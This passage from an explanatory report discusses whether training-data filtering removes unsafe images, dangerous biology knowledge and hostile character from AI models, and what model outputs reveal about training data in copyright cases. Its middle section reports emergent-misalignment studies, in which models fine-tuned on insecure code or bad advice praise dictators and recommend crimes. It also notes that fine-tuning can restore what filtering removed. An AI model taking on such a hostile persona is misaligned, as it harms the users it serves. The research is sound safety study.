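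Friedrich and colleagues warn against using their results as evidence about illegal content. They could not lawfully train or test on such material, and their categories do not match any legal definition. A company facing a claim about CSAM therefore cannot cite the floor as proof that a model trained on clean data would have produced the same images.

### Further training on safe pictures

Friedrich and colleagues also fine-tuned all seven models on about 3,100 attractive pictures that all four classifiers labeled safe. Unsafe outputs rose for every model. They rose from 16.6% to 25.3% for the model with a 0% share and from 20.6% to 26.6% for the model with a 1.2% share, which narrowed the gap between the two from 4.0 points to 1.3.

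The researchers suggest that fine-tuning made the models more capable and their pictures more realistic, which raises the measured rate whatever the new pictures show. If so, part of the original 16.6% was due to clumsy drawing, and the 0% model's first score understated its ability. The same process may explain why newer models do worse on this test. Among 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026, the unsafe share rose by about six points a year.

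The result could have come from overtraining, because the models went through the small set of pictures about 1,600 times. With the SafeCLIP model, this much training produced defective pictures that the classifier mistook for unsafe content. A run one twentieth as long avoided the problem and again raised the usual model's rate by 8.7 points. So someone can undo much of the benefit of filtering without adding any unsafe pictures, and perhaps without meaning to.

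### Removing children from the training data

Thorn advises keeping children and adult sexual content apart in training data, because filtering out a whole component should work better than filtering out a category whose parts remain elsewhere. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested this reasoning by removing images of children. They could not lawfully or ethically test the abusive combination itself, so they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. They left glasses in the training data, as adult sexual content would be, and checked whether a model could still combine them with a child.

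Finding the images of children was already difficult. The best of more than 20 automatic detection methods caught 93.9% of the images of children in a test set, but it also wrongly flagged 35% of the images without any. In a collection of billions, even this method would miss millions of images of children.

The team then trained models with and without the filter on two collections, one of 2.3 million images and one of 34 million. The filter removed about 27% of each collection. The researchers estimate that it missed roughly 9,800 images of children in the smaller collection and 519,000 in the larger, where it caught only 87% of such images.

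Filtering lowered raters' confidence that the pictures showed a child wearing glasses by more than two points on a seven-point scale. But at most 12 attempts were enough for at least a 95% chance of getting such a picture from a filtered model. A requirement of 12 attempts means that each one succeeded a little over one time in five. Only nine were needed with the filtered model trained on the larger collection, which suggests that filtering would protect even less at commercial scale.

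The children in the pictures also looked older with the filter, with raters putting their average age at about 15, compared with seven or eight without it. This may be because detectors miss teenagers more often than small children, or because the model drew partly on pictures of young adults. The researchers counted everyone under 18 as a child, as United States law does in its definition of CSAM, so pictures of teenagers under 18 still counted as failures of the filter.

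Removing images of children affected other subjects as well. The filtered model trained on the larger collection had more trouble drawing a playground, presumably because most photographs of people at playgrounds show children. When asked for a mother, filtered models drew older women, and the one trained on the larger collection made pictures of women that looked more like paintings. A filter with fewer false alarms solved some of these problems and created others. Friedrich's team could remove one image in 80 without visible harm to the model, but a developer who has to remove more than a quarter cannot expect the same.

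Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives "limited protection" to models whose weights stay private and none to open-weight models. Anyone who can retrain a model can teach it what the filter removed. They tested whether a perfect filter would prevent this by using a cartoon creature that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. No prompt they tried made the model draw the creature, even with a detailed description. After fine-tuning on pictures of it, the model drew the creature wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts.

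Adding glasses is much simpler than adding sexual content, and the researchers acknowledge that a model's ability may differ between the two. They also tested filtering without other safeguards. In a hosted service, each of those 12 attempts would have to get past refusals and other checks, and a company that monitors its users would have 12 chances to notice. Filtering that offers "limited protection" may still be worth having as one safeguard among several, but a developer who publishes the weights gives up most of the others.

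### Removing people altogether

Four years earlier, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) had removed a much larger part of the training data in *GLIDE*. They wanted to release a small image model without making it easy to produce deepfakes, so they filtered pictures of people out of several hundred million training images. They adjusted the filter to miss fewer than 1% of these pictures, then checked a batch of 1,024 images and found no misses. They also removed many violent images and images of two hate symbols.

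The team tried to get the model to produce people and never obtained a recognisable human. This is the clearest success for filtering in any of these experiments. The filter may still have been imperfect, because a sample of about 1,000 images without a miss is compatible with up to three misses in every 1,000. In a collection of this size, several hundred thousand pictures of people could have remained. The model apparently did not learn to produce people from whatever was left, which fits the idea that a component has to be common enough before a model learns it.

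The difference from the models without children probably has several causes. The filter for people missed a smaller share of the images it was meant to remove. A model trained without pictures of children can still learn from pictures of millions of adults, and a 17-year-old looks much like a 19-year-old. The closest material left to a model trained without pictures of people is animals and any dolls or statues the filter missed, since it also targeted human-like objects. GLIDE's filtered model was also small and weak by later standards, and one team's failure to get it to draw people in 2021 does not show that no prompt could have succeeded.

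The result held only for the model on its own. When Nichol and colleagues combined it with a publicly available CLIP model trained on unfiltered images, the two could produce some recognisable facial expressions. That CLIP model did about as well with a different image generator, so it had probably supplied the knowledge of faces. This supports the suspicion that the text encoder contributed to the floor in Friedrich's experiment. The filtered model could also still fill in missing parts of an existing picture, but any people came from that picture.

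A model that cannot draw people is useless for most illustration, advertising or film. GLIDE's filtered model was also worse than an unfiltered model of the same size at drawing subjects the filter had not targeted, including an orange triangle and the recycling symbol, perhaps because it had fewer pictures to learn from.

### Which kind of absence each study tests

These studies all removed something broader than one exact picture from the training data, but the amount that remained varied greatly.

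| Test | What the developers or researchers left out | What was absent | Could prompts alone still produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Images with more than a 0.1 probability of being pornographic | Most of a category | Yes, somewhat less often |
| Friedrich and colleagues, nudity | Images that one classifier flagged, or in a stricter test any of four | Most of a component | Yes, but less often |
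| Friedrich and colleagues, hate | The same | Combinations, with their parts still present | Yes, with no clear effect |
| Creţu and colleagues, children | Images that an automatic detector flagged | Most of a component, with adults still present | Yes, within 12 attempts |
| Creţu and colleagues, cartoon creature | Nothing, because the creature did not yet exist | A whole component | No |
| Nichol and colleagues, people | Images that a very sensitive filter flagged | Nearly all of a component | Not recognisably |

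Prompts failed only where a component was completely or almost completely missing and nothing similar could replace it. When a developer says it removed a category, it therefore matters how much of that category the filter missed and which related pictures it kept. Stability AI published its filter's cut-off for version 2, but most developers of open-weight video models disclose far less. Kamachee and colleagues checked the technical reports for ten popular video models and found only a single sentence, in one report, about filtering sexual content. They wrote to all ten developers, and the only one that replied said it had filtered its data but did not explain how.

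## Whether the same holds for text, knowledge and character

A chatbot can state a fact that somebody had to measure, such as the melting point of a metal. It can also prove a new theorem, which it may reach by reasoning from known results. If it insults its user, that is a matter of manner or character. In the image experiments, filtering worked when it removed nearly all of a component and nothing similar could replace it. Many facts meet both conditions, but a hostile tone hardly ever does.

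### Removing facts about dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained several language models from scratch to test whether removing documents about dangerous biology would leave a model ignorant of the subject. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, with 500 billion from ordinary web text and then 50 billion in a final stage that included more instructional and specialist material.

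The researchers had another model list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents, and treated any training document containing at least two of the terms as suspect. Their stronger filter removed every suspect document, which came to 8.42% of the main collection and 9.36% of the final collection. Their weaker filter did the same in the main collection, but removed only 4.96% of the final collection, because there it removed only suspect documents that a classifier also flagged. The classifier did not flag nearly half of the documents that the stronger filter removed from the final collection. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

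To avoid working with real weapons instructions, the team measured the effect with a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless laboratory knowledge. A model can score 46% on this set by always picking the longest of the four answers, so the team dropped every question that three other models could guess from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rated each answer separately, without seeing the others.

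On that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version they also did worse than the unfiltered model, though a method that suppresses knowledge after training lowered scores further. Filtering did not measurably harm the models' general knowledge, reading or common sense.

The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. That is more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles soon undid those safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. The difference fits the earlier account of refusals, in which post-training makes an answer improbable but leaves in place the knowledge that a filtered model largely lacks.

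O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 training steps a high barrier, since someone who can run 100 can easily run thousands more. They expect good training material to be harder to get. The project that compiled their documents and questions cost more than $200,000.

The filtered models could still use facts given to them in a prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in each prompt. The filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered one. They lacked certain facts but could still read, because they had learned to do so from the remaining text. An abstract in a prompt works like the photograph of the brown mare, because it supplies the specific content and leaves the model only the general part of the task. A chatbot that can search the web may therefore give a correct answer that its developer had removed from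 the training data.

### Filtering single words

A document filter can discard a whole article because of one paragraph, yet miss a stray sentence in an article about something else. A model can learn from such sentences if there are enough of them. Rathi and Radford (2026) recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from English web pages that occasionally quoted a French phrase.

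They therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the researchers either excluded them from what the model learned to predict or replaced them with a blank. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

Rathi and Radford express the effect of filtering as lost computing power. With medical tokens blanked out, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about one 30th. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Blanking out tokens slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology, but not of other subjects.

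*DETER* (2026) found that filtering medical text out of a model's pretraining data was easy to undo. In the largest models tested, with about a billion parameters, a filtered model needed training on only 100,000 tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. Training the model against medical text during pretraining raised this to 2.09 million tokens, still only a ten-thousandth of the amount used in pretraining.

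This seems to contradict the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies differ in subject, model size and, most importantly, what they measure. A model can get better at predicting medical text by learning its vocabulary and style, but it needs a specific fact to answer a question about a particular experiment. A retrained model may therefore write in a medical style long before it can answer medical questions correctly, so developers who want to check whether filtered knowledge is still missing should test for specific facts.

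### Working out a fact that no document states

Filtering could also fail if the model infers a missing fact from the remaining data. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances between a place called only "City 50337" and well-known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away.

A single distance can't identify the place, because it fits every point on a circle. A second distance narrows the location to at most two points, and a third is enough to choose between them. The model was trained on these distances one at a time, and the test prompts included none of them. It could still often identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about the country and its food, without writing out any reasoning. In other tests, models estimated a coin's bias from individual tosses, and wrote down a formula after seeing only pairs of inputs and outputs.

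The results were unreliable, and the model failed entirely on some formulas. The Paris test is also easier than recovering a deleted fact would be, because GPT-3.5 had already trained on a lot of text about Paris and only had to attach a new label to it. The coins and formulas were new to the model, but they were very simple.

Larger models seem to be better at this. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 in the experiments above. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o inferred which of several fictional chatbots had produced a set of examples, using descriptions of the chatbots from earlier in its training. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of doing so. A filter that works on today's small research models may therefore work less well on a model that is better at combining hints.

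The filtered biology models are a more direct test because the researchers had removed the facts from the training data. Those models were trained on plenty of other science and still scored at chance, so at that size they did not reconstruct what was missing. Even a model of unlimited size could not deduce some facts, such as the outcome of an experiment that could have gone either way, without some trace of the result. Other facts follow from what the training data does contain.

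### Proofs that nobody had written

Mathematics is the clearest case of the second kind. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The three that OpenAI withdrew the next day had a sign error. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

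These proofs are much better evidence of novelty than xAI's origami Cybertruck. If the training data had contained a solution to an open problem, somebody would already have solved it. A solution can go unnoticed in an obscure journal, but this is unlikely to explain hundreds of results. Mathematicians can also check that a proof is correct without knowing anything about the model's training.

Each proof was therefore new, but the model had been trained on mathematical papers and textbooks, which are full of other proofs and of the definitions and standard methods that a new proof can draw on. In this respect a proof resembles the blue horse in glasses, although its parts have to fit together by strict rules, sometimes over many pages. Some of the manuscripts may also contain a method that no earlier paper used, which would go beyond composition. Mathematicians would have to judge that for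 each proof.

This means that filtering a conclusion out of the training text may not be enough if the premises stay in. Rathi and Radford also worry that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, or from examples they find with a search tool. They still expect filtering to help, because a model that lacks the knowledge has to reason at length about the subject, which gives the developer more text to monitor.

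### Hostile answers after training on faulty code

Character behaves differently from facts and proofs. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. The model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

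Betley's team also trained a model on the same faulty code, but presented it as material for a computer security course. The hostility largely disappeared, so the code itself can't explain the hostility. The apparent intention of the assistant who wrote the code was different.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect with other kinds of bad advice. OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-4o on wrong answers about subjects such as health, law and personal finance. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. A version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests changed in much the same way, so a breakdown of refusals doesn't fully explain the hostility.

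In another experiment, Wang and colleagues only rewarded a model for wrong answers, without giving it any bad answers to imitate. A reward carries far less information than a written example, but the model still became broadly hostile, which suggests that the training had activated something already in the model.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) states that the hostile behaviours "were never present in training data". This is true of the examples about code, but very unlikely to be true of the pretraining data, which for a model like GPT-4o includes a large part of the public web, with its villains, trolls and extremists. Whether a behaviour was absent from the training data can therefore depend on which stage of training is meant.

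### Whether pretraining supplied the character

The leading explanation is that a model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of speaker, and the narrow fine-tuning makes one of the nastier ones more prominent. In Nadaf's version, the new examples serve as evidence about who is speaking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a malicious speaker starts with a probability of one in 1,000 and writes faulty code 80% of the time, while a helpful speaker does so 2% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each faulty answer multiplies the odds that the speaker is malicious by 40, so after two answers the probability is about 62%. In a security course, a helpful teacher would write faulty code too, so the same examples would hardly change the odds. Real training is more gradual, but the calculation accounts for both of Betley's results.

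Wang and colleagues looked for such a speaker inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity down into many separate features, to compare which features were active before and after the fine-tuning. They then strengthened or weakened individual features. Strengthening the most influential one, which they named the "toxic persona", made an ordinary GPT-4o hostile, and weakening it made the hostile versions behave better. To interpret this feature, they searched a collection of web text for the passages that activated it most, which were mostly quotations from morally questionable characters.

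Nadaf ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model, and found a pattern of activity linked to reckless speakers before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking that pattern during fine-tuning on bad advice cut hostile answers from 27.7% to zero, while adding it to the original model raised them to as much as 45.4%. But Qwen's developer had already post-trained the model, so the pattern could come from pretraining or post-training. Blocking it also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the drop to zero is less impressive. When Nadaf repeated the experiment with faulty code, the security-course version produced at least as many hostile answers as the ordinary one, contrary to Betley's result.

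In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran a million web documents through four open-weight models to find out what kind of text might give rise to these features. The features linked to hostility responded most to stories about villains and domination, and to sarcastic or mocking writing. Fine-tuning the models on these documents mostly made them incoherent rather than reliably hostile. When another AI model turned the same documents into questions and answers, models trained on these gave hostile answers up to about a tenth of the time. Questions and answers based on random documents generally had a weaker effect.

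Vetter and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the role of assistant rather than creating a new one. They add that a document can activate a feature without having helped to create it, and that they don't know whether these models' training data included the documents in question.

Controlled pretraining provides better evidence. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on collections of text that differed only in what they contained about AI. They asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action for an AI in thousands of invented situations. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%, and adding stories of badly behaved AI, about 1% of the training text, raised it to 51%. The added stories made no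 difference on a second set of questions, about situations that did not appear in them.

Adding stories of well-behaved AI reduced bad choices much more, to 9% on the first set of questions and from 40% to 6% on the second. Pretraining can therefore shape how a model behaves as well as what it knows, and a developer may gain more by adding good examples than by removing bad ones.

However, Tice and colleagues report that the filter did not prevent emergent misalignment, which appeared whichever collection they used for pretraining. Pretraining could still supply the hostile character, because the filter removed text about evil robots but left in text about human villains. A decisive test would pretrain a model on text without any hostile characters, but it is hard to see how anyone could remove them all from literature, history and the news.

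Some researchers doubt that the return of an old character fully explains the hostile answers. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning also makes models less consistent when they play a given role, as if their ability to keep characters apart had partly broken down. On current evidence, pretraining probably supplied the material for the hostile answers and the fine-tuning brought it out. The same may be true of Grok's Nazi slogans in July 2025, but nobody has published a test of this on Grok.

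Even if the material comes from pretraining, a developer has considerable control over whether the model produces it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that training GPT-4o more gently removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the model's performance on the intended task. Wang and colleagues reversed the misalignment almost completely with about 120 examples of secure code.

### Toxic text that makes toxicity easier to remove

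If characters and tones come from pretraining, a developer might want to filter abusive writing out of the training data. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models trained on filtered data produced less toxic text but were also worse at recognising it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tried the opposite. They trained small models on a fixed amount of cleaned web text and added different amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the total. They then used several methods to make the models less toxic, including steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes. This table shows how toxic the models' text was, on a scale from 0 to 100, when they continued openings from a standard test.

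| Method of reducing toxicity | Model trained on clean text | Model trained on 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan posts made the untreated model more toxic, but every method then worked better on it. Li and colleagues think that a model with few examples of toxicity stores the concept mixed up with others, so suppressing it damages unrelated abilities. With more examples, they think, the model stores the concept separately, which makes it easier to suppress. Steering worked best when 4chan posts made up about 10% of the text, but strong steering reduced the general language ability of the 4chan model more than that of the clean one. The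 models had only about a billion parameters, and the best share of 4chan posts could be quite different in a commercial system.

The first row is also relevant to inferring a model's training data from its outputs. The clean model was trained on almost no toxic text, yet it still scored 41.4. Many of the test's openings are already hostile to a minority group, so a model only has to continue in the same tone, which it can do with ordinary words.

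These results seem to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, in which filtering made models safer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the filters removed different things. A scientific fact is precise and appears in few documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of them. Toxicity and a willingness to help with harmful requests need no precise knowledge, and a model can pick them up almost anywhere. The team also tested another group's models, trained on text filtered for toxic and other harmful content, and found no consistent gain in resistance to retraining. They present this explanation as a hypothesis, but it matches the image experiments, where nudity followed the training data closely and hate did not.

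A similar difference appears in how easily models learn to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions. Those that had learned from text with the medical tokens blanked out refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary questions more often. They think this is because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That distinction doesn't work for insults, which are mostly made of familiar words.

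### What a text output reveals about the data

The best evidence that a model's output came from its training data is a specific fact that nobody could deduce. The harder the fact is to guess, the stronger the evidence. Suppose that a model trained on the fact gives the right answer 60% of the time. A model that wasn't trained on it and picks from four options is right 25% of the time, so a correct choice raises the probability that the fact was in the data from 50% to only 71%. If the model has to name the answer itself, and an untrained model would manage that 1% of the time, the probability rises to 98%. This assumes that the fact was not in the prompt or in a web page that the model had just looked up. A correct answer also doesn't identify the stage of training at which the model learned the fact, or the document it came from. A passage copied word for word is more useful for identifying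 the document.

A new proof, or a plan that follows from well-known facts, is evidence that the model learned the subject and how to reason about it, but not that anyone had written the proof or plan before. If a model works out something dangerous, its developer may therefore be telling the truth in saying that no such text was in the training data.

A hostile manner reveals the least about a model's pretraining data. Anyone who knows that a model was trained on the web can already assume that the data included insults, threats and the speeches of villains, and even a model trained on carefully cleaned text can produce something similar. When a chatbot turns hostile, its fine-tuning examples and system prompt are better places to look for the cause, and both are usually far smaller than the pretraining data. The exception is hostility with unusual details, which are evidence of a source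 just as other facts are. A model that uses the private nickname or running joke of one particular forum was probably trained on text from that forum or text quoting it.

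## When an output can be traced to particular training material

A chatbot that recites the refrain of a pop song word for word has almost certainly learned it from a copy of the lyrics. Such memorisation is much better evidence about the training data than the ability to produce a kind of content, such as love songs. A model can write a new love song from general patterns, including how verses rhyme and what these songs tend to be about. Reciting an existing song requires the songwriter's exact word at every point, even where many others would fit.

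### Why chance cannot explain a long passage

A language model produces text one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on those before it. Counting in whole words for simplicity, the probability that a model writes a particular passage of *n* words is

*P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ*

where each *p* is the probability of the right word after all the words before it. If every word has the same probability *q*, then *P* is *q* to the power *n*. This table shows the result for a model that has never seen the passage, with two invented values of *q*.

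| Length of passage | Chance of writing it if *q* is 0.5 | Chance of writing it if *q* is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 1 in 32 | 1 in 412 |
| 15 words | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 70 million |
| 25 words | 1 in 34 million | 1 in 12 trillion |

The value of 0.5 is generous, since few people could guess half the words of an unfamiliar song. The two longer lengths come from the Munich Regional Court's ruling on song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025). They are the lengths of a 25-word refrain and a 15-word opening. The opening is easier to guess than its length suggests, because each of its four lines begins with the song's one-word title. The chance of guessing the other 11 words, at 0.5 each, is 1 in 2,048.

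With Bayes' rule, we can use these figures to estimate how likely it is that a text was in the training data. Suppose the 25-word refrain initially has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having been in the data, and a model trained on it would recite it only once in 100 attempts. Even with *q* at 0.5, one recital raises the probability that the refrain was in the data to 99.7%. In Friedrich's experiment, by comparison, the model trained on flagged images was less than twice as likely as the filtered one to produce a picture of nudity.

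If a model fails to recite the refrain, we can learn almost nothing about whether the refrain was in its training data, because a model trained on it would usually fail too. For categories, a failure could be more informative than a success.

As with facts, the calculation applies only if the words came from the model rather than from the prompt or a web search. Repeated attempts matter less than they do with facts, because even 1,000 attempts would raise the chance of a lucky match to only about 1 in 34,000.

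### Measurements in images and books

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini and colleagues, 2023) counted a training image as extracted if a generated picture came within a set numerical distance of it. The paper didn't require an exact match because two copies of a photograph can differ in almost every pixel, for example after compression.

*Quantifying the Ease of Reproducing Training Data in Unconditional Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how Carlini's team measured memorisation in 16 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of very small photographs. They generated about a million pictures and compared each one with every training image, using this score:

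*score = distance to one training image ÷ (a constant × average distance to the nearest training images)*

A low score means the picture is much closer to one training image than to other similar ones. The division corrects for plain pictures, such as an empty sky, which may be close to many training images without copying any of them. The team identified 1,280 memorised images. These were nearly the same for every model the team used, which suggests that memorisation depended more on the images and the collection than on the particular model.

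Researchers suspect that duplication is the main reason a model reproduces particular training material. Training adjusts the model's weights 1,000 times as often for a film poster with 1,000 copies in the collection as for a holiday photograph with one. Developers can remove duplicates, but song lyrics appear on many websites with small differences in spelling and layout, so a search for exact copies would miss many of them.

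*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 14 models on passages from 200 books, estimating how likely each model was to produce the next 50 tokens exactly. The results varied widely between books and models, but larger models generally memorised more. Two of Meta's 70-billion-parameter models, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, appeared to have memorised most of several books, and a few entirely.

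Models from Meta, Alibaba and Google had memorised some of the same book passages. Other documents quote these passages, so a model that can reproduce only them may never have trained on the whole book. A verbatim match is therefore strong evidence that the words were in the training data, but weaker evidence of which document they came from.

Tests for exact matches also miss some memorisation. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) allowed up to five small edits per passage. A Llama 2 model's measured probability of producing one passage from *The Great Gatsby* was zero for the exact text but 86% for a version within five edits. The Llama 2 models had memorised much more of *Gatsby* than of Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*, which only the largest model had memorised to any notable extent.

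Allowing a few errors hardly weakens the evidence if the passage is long. If a model that was not trained on the text has a 50% chance of getting each of 50 tokens right, independently of the others, its chance of getting at least 45 right is about 1 in 475 million.

Memorisation also occurs in commercial models. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four and recovered two whole books still in copyright, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced with newer models. In most cases, the researchers recovered at least part of a book's first chapter, but the text often diverged after that. They usually made only one attempt per book, starting from its beginning, so they regard their results as a loose minimum. They also caution against using the results to rank the models.

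### Song lyrics in GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA, a German society that manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court I ruled largely in its favour. Neither side disputed that the lyrics had been in the training data of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but they disagreed about whether the models had memorised them and who was responsible for the copies in ChatGPT's answers.

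GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions with web search disabled, such as what the lyrics of a named song were. Some answers reproduced large parts of a song, while others mixed real lines with invented ones. For example, ChatGPT gave the exact refrain of "36 Grad" and then made up the first verse.

OpenAI argued that its models learn statistical patterns and do not store texts, and that the user alone makes any copy because the user's prompt largely determines the content. It said GEMA had provoked the outputs by testing prompts repeatedly and setting up custom versions of ChatGPT as "experts" in song lyrics.

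To show that users can steer a model towards a protected text, OpenAI's lawyers gave ChatGPT a riddle with 13 short questions. ChatGPT had to give, for example, the surname of a German goalkeeper and the product of 6 and 6. Together, the answers formed lines from two of the songs.

LG München I agreed that users can provoke an output, but thought the riddle supported GEMA's case. The riddle's author had to lead the model to the lyrics almost word by word, while GEMA's lawyers had supplied little more than a title. The probability calculation shows the same difference. Each answer in the riddle is easy to guess from its question, so a model could produce those lines without having seen the songs. GEMA's questions did not make the lyrics easy to guess, and the court ruled out chance because the texts were too long and complex.

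The court held OpenAI responsible because it had controlled the copying. OpenAI had chosen the lyrics as training data, trained the models and designed their architecture. A user who only starts the process with a simple prompt does not become the maker of the copy, although control might pass to a user who provokes the output. Users of online recording services do count as the makers of the copies, but the court rejected that comparison because OpenAI largely shapes what its models contain.

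The judges found OpenAI at least negligent because it had known about memorisation since 2021. That year, Carlini and other researchers, one of whom worked at OpenAI, extracted more than 600 passages of training data from GPT-2, and OpenAI confirmed the matches. This part of the ruling rests on what the company could foresee as well as on what was in its data.

The court also held that the models themselves contain copies of the lyrics, even if nobody can say which weights hold which line. It compared the models to MP3 files, which store music in compressed form. But it rejected GEMA's claim that OpenAI had violated the lyricists' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

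The ruling is not final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Regional Court Munich I ruled against the music generator Suno in another GEMA case, again treating memorisation in a model as copying.

### Watermarks in Getty Images v. Stability AI

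The photo agency Getty Images prints its name or that of its iStock brand across the pictures on its websites, and supplies clean copies only to customers who buy a licence. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes generated pictures with these watermarks, often distorted. The scene in such a picture may be new even though the watermark comes from the training data. The same grey banner appeared on a vast number of training photographs, so the model could learn it without memorising any one of them. A watermark is therefore good evidence that the training data included Getty's pictures, but it does not show which ones, or where the developer got them, because other websites may have reposted the watermarked copies.

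The High Court in London handed down its judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* on 4 November 2025. It did not decide whether training on Getty's photographs infringed copyright, because Getty had dropped that claim for lack of evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. Getty had also dropped its claim that some outputs copied its photographs, after Stability AI blocked the prompts involved. The court still had to rule on the watermarks and on whether the model itself was an illegal copy.

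Stability AI argued that users would consider themselves responsible for what they generated. The judge disagreed, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), because Stability AI had chosen the training data for many versions of the model and could also change how it handled certain prompts and filter the finished pictures. Users had much less control and did not want watermarks, and some had asked on Reddit how to remove them. The judge therefore treated the watermarks as Stability AI's own commercial communication and found that it had infringed Getty's trade marks.

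The finding is narrow. Only one example contained a mark identical to a registered iStock mark, and a few others contained marks similar enough to confuse customers. For later versions, which Stability AI had filtered to deal with the problem, the judge found "not one jot of evidence" that real users had generated watermarks. She gave little weight to pictures that Getty had generated for the trial under conditions unlike ordinary use. So courts judging what a product tends to produce may want evidence from ordinary users, even though a single contrived output can be enough to show what it is able to produce.

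The court also left out prompts that named Getty. Lewis Silkin infers that the parties and the court were less confident about holding the company responsible when a user deliberately asks for the mark. The Munich court went further, holding OpenAI responsible even though GEMA's lawyers had asked for the lyrics, because the words came from OpenAI's models. Neither ruling settles who is responsible when a user supplies a photograph and asks for a harmful change to it.

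On copyright, the High Court held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an "infringing copy" because they had never contained a copy of Getty's works. The Freelance describes the Suno ruling as directly contradicting this. The conflict may be smaller than it looks. Getty did not claim that the model stored its photographs, and the High Court had no evidence of memorised works to consider, whereas GEMA had shown that OpenAI's models reproduced lyrics almost on request.

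The High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point in a further ruling on 16 December, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), calling the question "both novel and important". She refused Stability AI permission to appeal against the trade mark findings. Hogan Lovells lists Getty's appeal as pending.

### What a likeness reveals about a person's photographs

OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on the lyrics, and Stability AI accepted that its data included at least some images from Getty's websites. A private person who suspects that a developer trained on her photographs will seldom get such an admission, and at first she often has only an output that looks like her.

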